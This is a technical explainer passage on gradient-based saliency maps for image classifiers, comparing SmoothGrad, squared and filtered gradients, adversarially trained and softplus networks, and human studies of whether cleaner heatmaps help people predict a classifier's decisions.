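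The original evidence for SmoothGrad comes from visual inspection of a random sample of 200 images. Smilkov and colleagues found its maps consistently more coherent than those of plain or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They left open whether the scatter they had removed reflected how the network actually classifies images. In 2025, Bacha and George used 10% noise because, they wrote, it makes heatmaps "more visually appealing".

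The noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. A black pixel stored as 0 becomes negative in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) calls the effect of such out-of-range samples inherent noise, puts its proportion at up to about 12.6%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it. The smoothed function is still well defined, but it depends partly on how the network responds to these invalid inputs.

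*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses two related methods, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad. NoiseGrad adds the noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad adds it to both. By the same calculation, NoiseGrad gives the gradient of the score averaged over many slightly different networks.

### Squaring before or after averaging

Sensitivity analysis needs squares, and the order of the two steps matters. Squaring first keeps derivatives of opposite sign from cancelling, but it can also change the order of the inputs when no derivative is negative. These are the values for the three-input network with σ = 1:

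| Input | Average derivative | Square of the average | Average of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.54 | 0.30 | 2.17 |
| x₂ | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| x₃ | 1.87 | 3.51 | 5.62 |

The first input ranks last if we average the derivatives before squaring, but it ranks second if we square them before averaging. This is because its derivative is usually 0 and occasionally 4, and squaring before averaging gives the occasional large value more weight.

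The average of the squared derivatives equals the square of their average plus their variance across the copies. It therefore depends on both the slope of the smoothed function and how much the original function's slope varies. For x₁, the variance accounts for 1.88 of the 2.17.

Averages of squared or absolute derivatives are not, in general, the gradient of any function. If a smooth function F had them as its gradient, differentiating ∂F/∂x₁ with respect to x₂ would give the same result as differentiating ∂F/∂x₂ with respect to x₁. For example, f(x) = x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁). When Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to each input, the average squared derivatives are x₂² + σ² and x₁² + σ². The derivative of the first with respect to x₂ is 2x₂, and that of the second with respect to x₁ is 2x₁. At (1, 2) these are 4 and 2, so no function has these averages as its gradient.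 The same is true of the average absolute derivatives, for which the corresponding values at (1, 2) are 0.95 and 0.68 when σ = 1.

The averaged squares are the derivative-based sensitivity measure from engineering, applied to noisy versions of one image instead of all possible inputs. Because the noise is independent and normal, σ² times an input's average square is an upper bound on the output variance that involves that input. A high value is again inconclusive, because the variance may be well below the bound. For x₁, the bound is 2.17 but the variance is 0.75.

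This may help explain why squaring before averaging did so well in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, although the compact shape of the removed areas may also be a reason. Muzellec and colleagues tested both SquareGrad, which averages the squared derivatives, and VarGrad, which keeps only their variance. Both scored 0.36 on the study's main measure, compared with 0.23 for SmoothGrad. The fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away therefore seem to contain information about which pixels matter, at least by that measure.

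### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues' own remedy, FORGrad, splits the gradient into spatial frequencies and deletes those above a cut-off. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method, as the one that gave the highest faithfulness on 1,280 photographs. They define faithfulness as the result of an insertion test, which adds the highest-scoring pixels to an empty image first, minus the result of a deletion test. The table shows faithfulness for ResNet50 on a different set of 1,280 photographs, where higher is better:

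| Method | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| SquareGrad | 0.36 | 0.36 |

RISE, the best method in the comparison, scored 0.41. It covers random parts of each image and reruns the network, which took 626 seconds for 100 images. Filtering the plain gradient added about a tenth of a second.

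The comparison sensibly used new photographs, but the cut-off was still tuned to the measure. Blurring alone improved most of the maps in Song and colleagues' tests, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a map explains the network better. On a second measure, which compares the relevance of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them, the plain gradient's score fell from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues dismiss this result because random maps with more fine detail score higher on that measure. If they are right, rough maps score higher on the second measure and smooth maps may score higher on the first, so neither can be used to determine how much detail a correct map should have.

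The filtered gradient does have an exact interpretation. Let P be the filter, which keeps the low frequencies of any image and removes the rest. For a change δ that contains only low frequencies, Pδ = δ, and because such a filter is symmetric,

∇f · δ = ∇f · Pδ = (P∇f) · δ

The filtered map predicts how the original network responds to small, smooth changes exactly as well as the full gradient does, but not how it responds to a change in a single pixel. SmoothGrad covers both kinds of change, but for a smoothed version of the network.

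### Training a network with cleaner gradients

Smilkov and colleagues also added noise to the training images and found that the resulting network had cleaner maps. Combining this with SmoothGrad gave the most coherent maps, again judged by eye.

Adversarial training uses harmful changes instead of random noise. If such a change can alter every pixel by up to r, the first-order approximation says that it can lower the score by

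r · Σ_i |∂f/∂x_i|

Training against such changes therefore favours networks with a small sum of absolute derivatives. A penalty on this sum tends to push many weak derivatives to zero while leaving a few strong ones. Shah and colleagues' adversarially trained networks are consistent with this, since their gradients left the uninformative block dark. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) recounts that Etmann and colleagues had linked robustness to more interpretable gradients in 2019, on problems the size of MNIST.

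Bhusal and colleagues trained networks normally, adversarially, and adversarially with an added smoothing block. The block blurs each of the network's early feature maps (the grids of values that a convolutional layer produces), mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. The table compares the plain gradients of the three kinds of network:

| Data set and measure | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
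|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST: accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion MNIST: sparsity | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fashion MNIST: output-side instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: output-side instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
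| ImageNette: output-side instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sparsity is measured by the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have the same value and close to 1 if only one pixel is nonzero. The index doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are, so a sparse map can still consist of isolated dots. Output-side instability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the class scores when the image is slightly altered, taking the largest value over altered versions that the network puts in the same class.

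Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes maps sparser but less stable on the output side, and that smoothing repairs this. Even with smoothing, however, instability stays above its normal level on all three data sets, and on CIFAR-10 it hardly changes.

The trade-off may also come partly from the formula. Adversarial training makes the class scores change less, which shrinks the denominator and raises the ratio even if the map is no less stable. The numerator divides each pixel's change by its original value, so tiny changes to the near-zero pixels of a sparse map count as large ones. When Bhusal and colleagues instead added random noise to the images and compared the maps with SSIM, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing made them more stable still.

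In the ROAD version of the deletion test, the plain gradient's AOPC on ImageNette was 0.13 for the first two kinds of network and 0.19 with smoothing. On the other data sets, the differences were at most 0.04. But the AOPC also depends on the network, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable.

The clearest drawback of adversarial training is the loss of accuracy, but it also makes the network more robust. Under attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 54.3% of images correctly, compared with 4.8% for the normal one. Someone who wants a robust network anyway gets the cleaner map without giving up anything more. But a map from a retrained network can't explain a decision the old network has already made.

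### Smoother activations and the explanation gap

Another way to change the network is to round off the ReLU's corner. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, use the softplus function:

softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the function approaches the ReLU as β grows. Replacing the ReLUs of the three-input network with softplus at β = 0.9 changes the gradient at (2, 1, 0) from (0, 1, 3) to (0.59, 0.71, 2.13), but also lowers the output from 5 to 4.54. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid this change in output by training with softplus from the start.

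They measure a map's complexity by its expected frequency, the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their power. They also define an explanation gap between a network f and the smoother function f̃ that a method implicitly explains:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

Since f̃ is usually unavailable, they estimate the gap by how far a method's expected frequency lies from that of the plain gradient. The plain gradient therefore has a gap of zero by definition. These are the averages over 1,000 images for convolutional networks trained on ImageNette, multiplied by 10,000:

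| Network and method | Expected frequency | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 |
| ReLU, SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| ReLU, integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 |
| Softplus, plain gradient | 0.202 | 0 |
| Softplus, SmoothGrad | 0.196 | 0.005 |

Changing the activation made the plain gradient smoother than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map, and the result is still the gradient of the network that makes the predictions. This is good evidence that ReLUs contribute to the scatter in convolutional networks' heatmaps. However, to compare networks of similar ability, the researchers stopped training at 60% validation accuracy on ImageNette. When they let training continue, the smoother networks ended up less accurate.

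The result doesn't hold for every architecture. In a vision transformer, replacing the ReLU with the smoother GELU raised the expected frequency from 0.239 to 0.248, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The choice of activation may matter less in transformers than the rest of the design. SmoothGrad also had little left to smooth in a pretrained transformer, where it lowered the expected frequency only from 0.222 to 0.221.

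The estimated gap is a weak measure of faithfulness. It compares only how much fine and coarse detail two maps contain, so moving every bright spot to another part of the image would leave the gap at zero. Integrated gradients have a gap of almost zero although they measure something different from the plain gradient. A large gap shows that a method changed the map, but the map can still be wrong when the gap is small.

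### Which function deserves the explanation

Mehrpanah and colleagues raise a more general objection to smoothing a map after training. The user wants to know about the network f, but the method describes a smoothed version, f̃, and nobody has checked how well f̃ predicts or how closely it matches f. Two networks that behave differently can even get the same explanation.

Adding a fast ripple to the three-input network shows what is at stake:

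f(x) + 0.01 · sin(1000·x₂)

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01, but at x₂ = 1 it raises the derivative from 1 to 6.6 and the squared-gradient score from 1 to 44, well above x₃'s score of 9. Averaging the gradient over enough noisy copies of the input, with σ = 0.1, removes almost all of the ripple's effect. The original and rippled networks then have practically the same smoothed gradient, although their true gradients are very different. With 50 copies, the averaged derivative still has a random error of about 1.

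Hiding steep local slopes could be a serious mistake when studying attacks that use tiny, precisely chosen changes. But the smoothed derivative of 1 is far more useful than the exact 6.6 for learning how the score responds to visible changes in x₂. Smilkov and colleagues defend their method by arguing that a local average is more meaningful than a derivative that fluctuates rapidly. I find this convincing as long as the user knows how large the input changes are. A user could even classify images by averaging the network's scores over noisy copies, in which case the smoothed function would determine the classification.

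The noise level σ therefore belongs among the choices that Sarpong and Commey want studies to report. Smilkov and colleagues chose σ by how good the map looked, but a map that looks good may not show what the user wants to know.

### Whether cleaner maps help people

A smoothed map could be less exact and still teach people more about the network. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this by having 1,150 online participants learn to predict a classifier's decisions. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images, each with the classifier's decision and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted its decisions for seven new images without heatmaps, so the earlier heatmaps could help only by teaching them a rule that also applied to the new images.

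The researchers used three tasks. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, another separated two families of plants by their leaves, and a third often confused two species of fox. About 30 people saw each kind of map for each task. The table shows their accuracy over the three sessions relative to people who had seen no maps, so 1 means no benefit:

| Task | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
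|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Foxes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

SmoothGrad helped significantly on huskies and wolves (p = 0.034), but the plain gradient did not. In the last session, participants predicted 78.0% of the decisions correctly after seeing SmoothGrad maps, 73.3% after plain gradients and 62.9% after no maps. Both methods helped significantly on leaves, and no method helped on foxes. These tests compare each method with no map, so they don't show that SmoothGrad is better than the plain gradient, even on huskies and wolves.

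The pattern makes sense if the right amount of detail depends on the task. A smooth map shows large areas of snow or grass well, while telling the leaves apart may depend on fine veins and edges. Simpler maps, meaning those with smaller JPEG files, also tended to be more useful on the husky task, but the leaf task showed no clear relation. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because the two species look alike in the highlighted regions. A map that highlights the ears doesn't show which feature of the ears the classifier uses, and removing scatter can't add that information.

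They also found that methods with better deletion results were not more useful to people, and if anything less so. This is a good reason not to assume that the gains from frequency filtering help people understand a network's predictions.

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps of 20 images from all three kinds of network. The students rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for normal training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the map with smoothing the easiest to understand.

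The students didn't have to predict anything, so these ratings show what they liked rather than what they learned. They also rated how much the map made them trust the classification, with averages of 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. They trusted the classification more when the map was cleaner, though the networks that produced the cleaner maps were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images from the same two data sets.
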